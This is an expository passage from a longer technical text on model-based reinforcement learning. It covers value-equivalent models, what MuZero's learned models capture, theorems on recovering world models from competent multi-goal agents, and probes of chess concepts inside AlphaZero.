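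$$\tilde T^{\pi}v=T^{\pi}v\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V$$

Each function tests the model. Suppose the vase robot's model is right except that, whenever a careful attempt fails, it predicts that the vase will break by itself, with no penalty. A function that gives whole and broken vases the same value cannot reveal this mistake, but a function that is 0 for a whole vase and 1 for a broken one can. With the second function, the true update for the careful action beside a whole vase is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.5, while the model's update is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95.

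Adding policies or functions to the test can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast the set of acceptable models shrinks when the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities P are in doubt. With m policies and k functions, none of which is redundant given the others, the number of dimensions left is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 4 states, 2 actions and 2 policies, the bound is 24 with one function, 16 with two, 8 with three and 0 with four. At 0 only the true model remains.

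A model of this environment has eight combinations of state and action, each with four probabilities that sum to 1, so it has 8 × 3 = 24 free numbers before any test. The bound is still 24 after the first of these functions because it must hold even if that function is constant, and a constant has the same expected value in every model. If no weighted sum of the functions is constant, the first function removes eight dimensions, and three functions are enough to determine the true model.

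Testing two policies is enough here because there are two actions. The update for any policy is a mixture of the updates for "always take the first action" and "always take the second", so testing those two covers every policy. Likewise, a model that passes for two functions passes for all their weighted sums. A few tests can therefore constrain a model far more than their number suggests, which limits how much of the world a learner can ignore.

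Grimm and colleagues compared models trained this way with models of the same size trained to predict the next state. On Four Rooms, a small grid maze, and Catch, a simple ball-catching game, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and the advantage was largest when the models were smallest. In these tests the functions were the true value functions of random policies, which a real learner would not have. However, the advantage persisted on Catch and on a pole-balancing task when the functions were ones the learner could represent.

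### Comparing values instead of single updates

Under the 2020 definition, only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and all functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) loosened this definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* by comparing the results of k updates in a row. They call this order-k value equivalence, and the 2020 definition is the case k = 1.

A model can be badly wrong about single steps and still pass a higher-order test, which compares updates over several steps. For example, suppose a guard walks back and forth between two rooms forever, earning 1 each time he leaves the first room and 0 each time he leaves the second. In the model, the guard never moves, but earns 0.526 per step in the first room and 0.474 per step in the second. The model's one-step updates are wrong, but with a discount factor of 0.9 every two-step update is correct, because after two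 steps the real guard is back where he started and has earned the same discounted total as the guard in the model. Grimm and colleagues construct pairs like this for rings of any length.

As k grows, repeated updates converge to the value function of the policy, whatever function they started from. The choice of functions drops out, and a single condition remains:

$$\tilde V^{\pi}=V^{\pi}\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

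This is proper value equivalence. The model of the motionless guard satisfies it because the two rooms have values of 5.26 and 4.74 in both accounts.

Even if Π contains every policy, models other than the true one may satisfy the proper version of the condition. The original version rules them out by testing each policy against every function, since any mistake in a model changes the result for at least one function. Because the proper version tests each policy only against its own value function, a model can satisfy it despite mistakes that cancel out in the long run. Grimm and colleagues drew one such model at random for Four Rooms. It had many diagonal moves that the maze forbids, yet every policy had the same value in it as in the maze.

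Such a model is still good enough for optimal planning. Suppose it gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The best deterministic policy in the model is then also the best deterministic policy in the real environment. Every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so a planner that finds the best one in the model has found an optimal policy for the environment.

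The argument needs all of the deterministic policies, as the faulty vase model shows. Set the penalty for breaking a vase at c = 0.07, so that the robot should rush. The robot starts with a whole vase, and its four deterministic policies have these values:

| Beside a whole vase | Beside a broken vase | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| rush | rush | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| rush | careful | 0.93 | 0.93 |
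| careful | careful | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| careful | rush | 0.909 | 0.95 |

The model correctly predicts the value of three of the four policies, but the planner picks the fourth. In the model, the robot can be careful once, wait for the vase to break without a penalty, and then rush. A planner picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick one that the model overrates.

### Features that never affect value

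Suppose each state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. For a walking robot, y could be a film playing in the background. According to the 2021 theory, a properly value-equivalent model may then give y any dynamics.

The models in the proof keep the true rewards and the true probabilities for x, but y jumps to some fixed value y₀ after every step. The Bellman update averages a policy's value function over the next state. Since the value doesn't depend on y, the jump doesn't change the update. Each choice of y₀ gives a different acceptable model. These models fail under the original definition with all functions, because they give the wrong update for the function that is 0 when y equals y₀ and 1 otherwise.

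At c = 0 the vase is a feature of this kind, provided that Π contains only policies that ignore it. A model could then predict that vases shatter at random or mend themselves, and its values would still be exact. Its values can be wrong for a policy that responds to the vase. For example, a robot that is careful around whole vases and rushes past broken ones has a true value of 0.909 beside a whole vase, even at c = 0, but the model predicts 0.95.

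If Π contains every deterministic policy, the condition can hold only where the choice of action never affects value. Wherever one action is better than another, some policy takes the better action for one value of y and the worse action for another, so that policy's value depends on y. The result about irrelevant features and the guarantee of optimal planning therefore cannot both apply to the same set of policies in any problem where actions affect value. They can be reconciled if the planner also considers only policies that ignore y. In MuZero, the representation network can impose that limit, because a policy computed from a code cannot react to anything the code leaves out.

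### From the loss to the theory

Does MuZero's training aim at proper value equivalence? Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified form of it does, for one policy. They dropped the policy predictions from the loss and used squared errors for the rest:

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[(G_{t+k}-\hat v^{k})^2+(r_{t+k}-\hat r^{k})^2\Big]$$

They measured a model's error for a policy π by starting from the true value function and applying K updates in the model. A properly value-equivalent model would leave the function unchanged, so any movement is error. MuZero doesn't have the true value function, only an estimate v. The proof therefore goes from one end of the error to the other in three stages. It replaces the true values with v inside n real updates, swaps the n real updates for K updates in the model, and then puts the true values back. Each update, real or modelled, multiplies differences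 by at most γ, so the first and last stages cost at most γⁿ and γᴷ times the error in v:

$$\lVert V^{\pi}-(\tilde T^{\pi})^{K}V^{\pi}\rVert\le(\gamma^{n}+\gamma^{K})\,\lVert V^{\pi}-v\rVert+\lVert(T^{\pi})^{n}v-(\tilde T^{\pi})^{K}v\rVert$$

The loss limits both terms on the right. At the starting code, it compares v with n steps of real rewards, which keeps v close to the truth. At the later codes, it compares the imagined rewards and values with the real ones, which keeps the two kinds of look-ahead close to each other. The model's squared error is therefore at most a constant times the average loss, so it would go to zero if the loss did.

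The proof assumes that the largest error in v is at most a fixed multiple of its average error, and it averages over the states the policy visits. More importantly, it covers only the policy that MuZero is currently following, while guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and training the model to predict their values too. Across 500 million frames per game, this raised the median Atari score by a small but significant amount.

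### What trained MuZero models get right

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how closely the learned models match the theory. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. Since the tasks were deterministic, they could compare the rewards a model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

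The first and easiest test was to evaluate the agent's own policy with each model. The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the horizon, even within the number of steps used in training. These models therefore don't meet the strict definition of value equivalence, even for the one policy that Grimm and colleagues' proof covers.

Next they listed every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also saved each agent at many points in its training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies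 the same agents later learned, so an early model could not have shown how good those policies were.

Their last experiment removed the policy prior, so the search treated all actions alike. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
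| Steps the model looks ahead in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Steps it looks ahead in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Search without the prior | works to some extent | fails | fails |
| Search with the prior, against the prior alone | better | better | no better |

The same search did much better with a perfect model, so the problem is the learned model. Part of the failure probably comes from searching farther ahead than the model did in training, since free search worked at all only in the task where it went just slightly farther. But error also rises with unfamiliarity among sequences of the same length, so distance can't be the whole explanation. A free search visits many unfamiliar sequences and favours those with the highest predictions, just as the planner in the vase example picked the one policy whose value its model overestimated. When He and colleagues compared the two kinds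 of search in Cart Pole, the search with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and made smaller errors. So the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable, in addition to saving time as it did in AlphaZero.

The evidence from Go is more favourable to the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 10 seconds per move after training it with about 0.1 seconds, and it still played as well as a search with perfect knowledge of the rules. However, the prior and the value network guided MuZero's search, so the result doesn't show that the model is accurate for moves no good player makes. On Atari, more search helped only a little, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations.

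Value equivalence is therefore a good description of what MuZero's training aims at, but a poor description of what the training produces. The learned model is accurate mainly near the agent's own behaviour. That limits what we can infer about the concepts it keeps. Suppose a MuZero robot learns at c = 0.5 to be careful around whole vases. Its codes have to distinguish whole vases from broken ones, because the best action differs. But the better it learns this, the less often it rushes past a whole vase, and the less recent experience it has of what happens then. Its predictions about breaking a vase could become unreliable because it has learned not to break them. (Training for many different goals would give an agent a wider range of behaviour to model.)

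### When even the simplest exact model is too big

Exact equivalence is also out of reach for a learner whose model is too small. In 2022 Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allowed each update in the model to miss the true one by up to ε. They then bounded how much an agent can lose by planning with such a model. If the test functions are estimates of the value functions of all policies, each of them wrong by at most δ, and π̃ is the best policy in the model, then

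$$\lVert V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\rVert\le\frac{2(\varepsilon+2\gamma^{k}\delta)}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

With single updates, a discount factor of 0.9, exact value functions and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.2. That is more than twice what the vase robot at c = 0.5 loses if it never looks at the vase and is always careful. The guarantee extends to models that earlier theory did not cover, but small errors quickly weaken it.

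In the exact theory, adding test functions always brings the learner closer to the truth. When some error is tolerated, a small model that cannot satisfy all the functions has to spread its errors over them. It can therefore do better by matching a few functions closely than by matching many roughly. Grimm and colleagues trained models of different sizes on Four Rooms against 1 to 19 random functions. Among the small models, some trained on fewer functions led to better policies than those trained on more.

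It still needs a way to choose the few things. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice as a problem in rate-distortion theory. In the vase example, the robot compressed the state it was in. Here, the agent compresses its beliefs about the whole environment. The rate is the number of bits that the simplified model M̃ carries about the true environment M, and the distortion is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, or between their optimal action values. For a tolerated distortion D, the agent looks for

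$$\min_{\tilde M}\;I(M;\tilde M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big]\le D$$

Before each episode, their algorithm draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and compresses it. It then plays the best policy for the compressed version and updates its beliefs with what happened. An older method, posterior sampling, skips the compression, so it keeps trying to learn everything about the environment, including details that don't matter.

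If the agent can retain only R bits and D is the smallest distortion possible with R bits, its expected total loss over K episodes of H steps, measured with optimal action values, is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R}+2K(H+1)\sqrt{D}$$

The first term is the loss from having to learn the simplified model, and its average per episode shrinks toward zero as episodes accumulate. The second is the loss from the simplification itself, which remains however long the agent learns. If episodes last 10 steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and D is 0.0001, this permanent loss is at most 0.22 per episode out of a possible 10. Γ̄ is an upper limit on the squared loss that the agent accepts per bit it learns. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that such a limit exists and leave the proof to later work. They also leave open how to run the algorithm on problems with high-dimensional observations, such as camera images,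 so their analysis describes what an ideal bounded learner would model, not what any trained system does.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of distortion. For an exact model of an environment small enough to list in a table, the bound grows in proportion to the number of states if the agent preserves Bellman updates. If the agent preserves only optimal action values, it grows with the square root of that number. This second target is the counterpart of the Q* grouping and has the same drawback, since it discards any distinction that matters only to an agent that behaves suboptimally.

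Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the idea with an environment made of N separate problems that the agent faces all at once, where the nth problem gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They expect an agent with limited capacity to learn the first few problems and ignore the rest, whose contribution they call negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on N. If there are 1,000 problems and each gives its maximum reward, the first ten contribute a total of about 2.9 per step and the other 990 about 4.6. A learner that drops distinctions one at a time because each adds little reward can therefore lose most of the reward available. If the nth problem gave at most 1/n² instead, all the problems after the tenth would together contribute less than 0.1 per step.

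### Adding other targets to value

Value also gives a weak training signal early on, when the learner's own value estimates are still poor. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines two losses. Its model predicts the codes that follow a sequence of actions. The first loss, self-prediction, pulls each predicted code towards the code of the real observation. The second requires only that the predicted and real codes give the same action values. With self-prediction alone, the values computed from predicted codes were consistently inaccurate. With both losses, the agents set new records for methods without search on two benchmarks that allow little experience. EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero, also adds a self-prediction loss, and according to Yue and colleagues it was the first program to exceed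 human performance on the low-experience Atari benchmark.

He and colleagues hypothesise that such mixtures work because a value-only loss, although it constrains the codes least, also gives the learner the least information per experience. Richer targets may therefore generalise better when data is scarce. A 2025 comparison of robot controllers by Luo, Ni and colleagues gives this some support, since predicting the next code filtered out noise most reliably, although the comparison did not include MuZero. Kim (2026) arranges world models on a scale from those that reconstruct every pixel to those that keep only value, and argues that no point on it is best for every purpose, because reconstruction helps when a task depends on geometry and wastes capacity when it does not.

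Adding camera-image reconstruction as a target forces a model to keep track of a feature like the vase at c = 0. Self-prediction encourages this much less, because if the code leaves out the vase, the next code does too, and the model can still predict that next code perfectly.

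## Agents trained on many goals

A learner with one reward can leave out whatever never affects that reward, as the vase robot does at c = 0. But a distinction that is irrelevant to one goal may matter for another. Training on enough goals may constrain an agent so much that its values or actions contain an accurate model of the world, even though nobody trained it to predict anything.

### Two squares at the same distance

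*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts with a maze in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and nothing otherwise. A square d steps from the goal is then worth γ^d, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, every square two steps away is worth 0.81. If a move leads to one of two such squares, the agent values the move at 0.81 either way, so one cannot tell from its values which square the move leads to.

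Now suppose we train the agent on a second goal, one step from A and four steps from B. For this goal, landing on A is worth 0.9 and landing on B is worth about 0.66. If the agent values the move at 0.9, the move leads to A.

The puzzle is harder when a move's outcome is random. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a move can end on the left, middle or right square. For the first goal, the left and middle squares are worth 0.9 and the right one 0.81. The agent values the move at 0.882, which is 0.9 − 0.09 × 0.2, so the move ends on the right with probability 0.2. The split of the remaining 0.8 between left and middle is still unknown. For a second goal, the middle square is worth 0.81 and the other two 0.9. The agent values the move at 0.873, so the middle square has probability 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the left. Two goals are enough for three squares because the probabilities sum to 1.

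### Working backwards from values

The same reasoning works for any finite environment. Let M be a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state, whose entries give the reward for landing in that state plus the discounted value of being there. For each state s and action a,

$$M\,P(s,a)=Q(s,a)$$

where P(s,a) lists the probabilities of the next states and Q(s,a) lists the action's value for each goal. Reinforcement learning normally runs from the transitions to the values. Letcher and colleagues run it the other way, with a method they call P-learning, which holds the values fixed and adjusts a guess at the transitions until the two sides agree as closely as possible. They prove that in finite problems the simplest version converges to

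$$P_\infty=M^{+}Q+(I-M^{+}M)\,P_0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, P₀ is the initial guess, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a matrix that undoes M as far as possible. The first term is the part that the values determine. The second uses the initial guess to supply whatever the values don't determine, and it is zero if no column of M is a weighted sum of the others.

In the vase example, suppose every goal concerns only where the robot is. The columns for "room B, vase whole" and "room B, vase broken" are then identical. If the initial guess gives the two outcomes equal probability after a rush, the final model does too, even though rushing always breaks the vase. A goal that rewards the robot only for arriving with the vase whole would make the columns differ and correct the mistake.

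The number of goals needed depends on the environment:

| Environment | Goals that are enough to identify the transitions |
|---|---|
| Finite, one outcome per action | 1, for almost every reward function |
| Finite, at most N outcomes per action | N − 1 if the possible outcomes are known, otherwise 2N − 1 |
| Finite, any outcomes | As many as there are states |
| Continuous, one outcome per action | A large finite number if rewards fade smoothly with distance; goals covering the whole space if rewards are all-or-nothing |
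| Continuous, with chance | Goals filling some region if rewards fade smoothly, or covering the whole space if not; proved only for agents that behave the same way whatever the goal |

The first row is consistent with the maze, where one goal was not enough, because a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows. If a designer adds a little random noise to the reward of each square, A and B will almost certainly have different values. But the difference may be tiny, and it helps only if the agent's values are precise enough to reflect it.

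Evaluating more policies cannot replace adding more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four up, there are environments that cannot be identified using only one reward function, even if the value of every policy is known at every discount factor.

### Recovered models of a maze and a robot arm

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on agents that learn only action values. They first used three versions of the Four Rooms maze, each with 68 squares. They extracted a model from each agent and used it to plan for goals the agent had never seen.

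| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Result of planning in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Goes where the agent aims | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes where the agent aims half of the time, and to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the first version, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

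The first two results match the theory, but the experimenters helped in both cases. They added noise to the rewards in the deterministic maze. In the windy maze, they told the extraction program that a move can end only on the same square or one of its four neighbours, which leaves five possible outcomes, so four goals are enough. The third result is much better than the guarantee, which requires 68 goals, probably because nearly all moves there have a single outcome and the program also rules out negative probabilities.

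Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent trained on four goals, each a point for the fingertip to reach. Planning inside the extracted model then gave near-optimal results on three new goals: reaching a point twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. No training goal had rewarded speed, but the agent still needed to take it into account, because a fast arm and a slow arm in the same pose will soon be in different places and so have different values. The vase's condition at c = 0 has no such effect on the values, because it never affects where the robot ends up.

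The agent's values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, while the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This can happen because P-learning depends on how the values of successive states fit together, which training can get right even where the values themselves are too high or too low. The small error also makes the model look better than it is, because the extraction network starts by predicting that nothing moves, which is nearly true over one short time step. The successful plans are better evidence of the model's accuracy, since planning would fail if the model predicted no movement.

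Letcher and colleagues then trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes. The rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so the better agents almost always contained the more accurate models. But all 42 agents learned the same four goals and differed only in depth and width. A larger network may improve both performance and model accuracy, so the correlation does not show that agents perform well because of the model.

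### The good regulator theorem

Recovering a model from some agents does not show that every competent agent must contain one. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove this more general statement in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to events in a system and is meant to keep the outcome as constant as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy, the uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

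The best regulator is the one that makes outcomes vary least, and all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, it could reduce the variation by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often. Since one response per event is enough, the simplest of the best regulators has a fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model of the system.

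The proof is sound, but the word "model" overstates the result, because a mapping that gives the same response to every event also counts as a model. By this definition, a robot that is careful whatever the state of the vase contains a model of the vase. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that, with such a permissive definition, the theorem gives no evidence that internal models are necessary. Conant and Ashby conceded that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, provided it is more complicated than necessary.

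*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general claim by changing what it means to have a model. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. However, these beliefs depend on both the regulator and the observer's choices, and they can be trivial.

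A more demanding repair, in the essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, requires the regulator to store information before it knows its task. For example, the robot might look into room A in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether to fetch a parcel through the room or put flowers in the vase. If it remembers nothing about the vase, it will do badly on some afternoons. Suppose that, for any two different conclusions it could draw from its morning look, some afternoon task calls for different actions. Its memory must then distinguish the two conclusions. If the robot also stores no more than it must, it stores exactly the probabilities of the system's states given what it saw. Results like this, which let us infer what an agent contains from how well it performs, are called selection theorems.

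### Competence over long sequences

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a selection theorem with numbers in it. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "repair the machine, or else find an engineer". They assume that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An experimenter who watches only which actions it chooses for which goals can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

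$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 100 and δ = 0.02, this gives an error of at most 0.072 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. For example, a careful robot that broke one vase in a hundred could be this competent and still treat breaking a vase as impossible.

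The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at bringing about the next state even if we can't infer limits on any transition probability from its choices.

In their experiment, agents learned from random wandering in an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered models still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents mastered longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

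### Betting on what an action will do

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average, and allows it to choose at random. The argument uses goals that work like bets. Suppose somebody returns the vase robot to room A after each attempt to cross the room. Before making 100 careful attempts, the robot must commit to a prediction, either that at most k will succeed or that more than k will. It achieves the goal if its prediction is correct.

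The true probability of success is 0.5. A bet on "more than k" is almost certain to win when k is 10, and a bet on "at most k" is almost certain to win when k is 90. A perfect robot switches from the first bet to the second at k = 50. An experimenter can therefore estimate the probability by counting the values of k for which the robot bets on "more than k" and dividing by 100.

To see what happens when the robot makes mistakes, say the better claim wins with probability ½ + m, where m is the margin. The other claim wins with probability ½ − m. If the robot picks the worse claim with probability w, its regret, the share of the achievable success that it gives up, is

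$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{2m}{\tfrac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

At a margin of 0.25, the better claim wins three times as often as the other, and always picking the worse one costs two thirds of the achievable success. An average regret of 0.02 therefore allows the robot to get clear bets wrong at most 3% of the time. On closer bets, mistakes cost little, so low regret says little about what the robot knows. But there are few close bets, because they all lie near the switching point. Adding the two sources of error, Nayebi shows that for any chosen margin γ the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

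$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\quad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

where δ̄ is the average regret. With γ = 0.25, n = 100 and δ̄ = 0.02, the close bets contribute 1.732/10 = 0.173 and the clear bets 0.02/0.667 = 0.03. The total is about 0.20, before the smaller terms.

An error of 0.20 is large for a probability. Part of it comes from the proof, which uses a deliberately loose inequality to bound the number of close bets. By the usual bell-curve approximation, only about 7 of the 100 thresholds are that close, not 17, which would halve the error to about 0.10.

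A more serious weakness is that the bound averages error over every combination of state, action and next state, most of which never occur in a large environment. A useless model that gives every transition a probability of zero has an average error of one divided by the number of states. In a maze of 68 squares that is 0.015, half of what the regret term alone allows when average regret is 0.02, so the bound guarantees nothing useful there. The bound that Richens and colleagues derive avoids this problem because it shrinks to zero for impossible transitions, but it assumes the agent is competent at every goal.

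Nayebi's argument works better for memory, when the agent cannot see everything. Two histories are predictively equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all futures under every sequence of actions. Suppose the robot is outside a closed door and has heard either a crash or nothing. The camera image is the same either way, but the histories are not equivalent, because if the robot opens the door, it will see shards with probability 0.9 after a crash and 0.1 after silence. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to bet the same way, so its average regret over the two is at least 0.44. If such pairs make up a tenth of all its tests, a robot with an average regret of 0.02 must have different memory states for the two histories in more than half of the pairs.

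Simple bets reveal only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, since it makes the same choice at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

### Do agents with the same tasks agree?

If an agent must make certain distinctions to perform well, two agents that face the same tests might make the same ones. Nayebi proves that they do under certain conditions. Each history has a list that records which way to bet on every test, or "too close" if the margin is below γ. As regret approaches zero, no agent can merge two histories whose lists have opposite bets on any test. Suppose also that each agent is minimal, meaning that it never separates two histories with the same list, and that any two different lists have opposite bets on at least one test. The agents then divide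 up the histories in the same way, and their memory states differ only in how they are labelled.

Minimality does half the work here, and good performance does not guarantee it. An agent loses nothing on these tests by remembering the colour of every building it passes. Nor are trained networks known for discarding what they do not need. A more realistic conclusion is that agents with the same tasks share a core of necessary distinctions and differ in what they keep beyond it. Even the shared core may take different forms, since one robot could store the vase's condition in a single number and another could spread it over a thousand. (The theory of natural latents seeks a basis for agreement that does not depend on shared tasks.)

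Letcher and colleagues trained two agents with different goals on MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill. One agent had four target positions and the other four target speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Some agreement is to be expected because position and speed determine each other over time, but the true dynamics don't account for the errors the models share. Part of the agreement may come from the method, since both agents had the same kind of network and the experimenters used the same kind of extraction network on both.

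### Models of only some actions

The theorems so far assume that an agent is competent at everything it could do, but most agents need only a small part of that competence. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, assume competence only at tasks made of affordances. An affordance is a situation paired with an action that reliably has the intended result there. For example, picking up a block is an affordance if nothing is on top of it. They prove that an agent competent at long tasks made of afforded actions must encode a model of those actions. The theorem does not require a model of other actions. If the vase robot never intends to break anything, rushing past a whole vase is not among its affordances, so the robot can be fully competent in this sense without a model of what rushing past the vase would do.

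A partial model helps by leaving less to search. Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated task where a robot arm moves three blocks close together. A search over every action found no reward within its budget of four simulations, but when the language model first listed the possible actions, the search found a reward after an average of 2.75 simulations. The comparison covers only four runs, and the filtered search made slightly more calls to the language model, 43 against 40. The researchers also told the language model what makes a block movable, so the comparison tests whether a partial model is useful, not whether competence produces one.

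If a task needs an action that the partial model omits, a search inside the model will never find a solution. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability, which slows the search a little but allows it to succeed.

### Distinctions that no goal tests

Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals". The variety of goals therefore matters more than their number. A delivery robot could train on ten thousand addresses and have no reason to keep track of a vase, but a single goal that rewards leaving the vase unbroken would give it a reason to do so.

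An agent can lack some human concepts even if its goals identify every transition probability. Nayebi gives an abstract example, adapted here to a vase. A robot can pass a vase on the left or on the right, and the vase falls half of the time on either side. In one house, a gust of wind determines whether the vase falls, whatever the robot does. In another, the gust determines which side the robot would have to pass on for the vase to fall. The transition probabilities are the same in both houses. Suppose the robot passes on the left and the vase falls. In the first house it would have fallen anyway, but in the second the robot could have saved it by going right. People care about that difference when they ask whether the robot is to blame, but an agent could have the highest possible success rate on every goal of the kind these theorems use without representing it.

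Recovering a model from an agent also does not show that the agent represents that model. A table of distances between cities contains enough information to draw a map, though it contains no map. Similarly, P-learning builds its model in a separate network, and the agent may never compute a next state. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model its policy encodes.

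The experimenters also supply the list of states. When they work out from an agent's values where a rush leads, "vase whole" and "vase broken" are already among the possible answers. A correct answer shows that the values depend on the vase in the right way, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to the concept.

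## Chess and Hex concepts inside AlphaZero

Chess players have spent centuries naming features of a position, such as a pinned pawn, an exposed king or a pair of bishops. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. It started from the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that this makes AlphaZero a good test of whether a learner arrives at human concepts by itself, because it cannot have copied them from human data.

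Its network takes a board and produces two outputs: v, an estimate of the final result, and p, a probability for each move. A tree search uses both to choose a move, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the result of the game, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the last term is a small penalty on large weights. Nothing in this loss refers to bishops or pins. If two positions have the same expected result and the search treats the moves in the same way, the network can give both positions the same code at no cost. This standard is close to the a* grouping, which merges states that share an optimal action and its value. It is slightly finer, because π covers every move and not only the best one.

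AlphaZero's network can discard even more information than MuZero's, because AlphaZero's search uses the real rules and board and can look up anything the network has discarded.

### Reading 209 concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts at every layer of the network and at many points in its training. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish, a chess program that at that time evaluated positions by adding up hand-written scores for things such as material, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A program can calculate all of these from the position, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

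They drew positions from 100,000 human games, ran them through the network and recorded the activations. For each concept, layer and checkpoint they fitted a sparse linear probe. With z for the activations and y for the value of the concept, the probe for a numerical concept solves

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_i\big(w\cdot z_i+b-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term pushes most of the weights w to zero. A probe this simple can't do much chess calculation, so if it predicts a concept well, the network has probably already computed that concept. But some concepts are easy to read from the board itself, so the same probes were also run on the raw input and on the network before training. A concept counts as learned only if the probe predicts it better from the trained network than from either of these.

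Many of the concepts became much easier to read as AlphaZero trained, mostly within the first tens of thousands of its million training steps. Whether a player is in check was clearest in the upper layers, and the balance of material was clearest in lower layers. The bishop pair was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers. Some concepts, including material, became harder to read again in the last layers. The probes also did poorly on several concepts about pawns. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

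McGrath and colleagues also ran the regression in the other direction, predicting the network's value output from a handful of concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. The piece weights settled near the values beginners learn, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's judgements largely follow human ones, but it doesn't show that the network computes its judgements by counting pieces.

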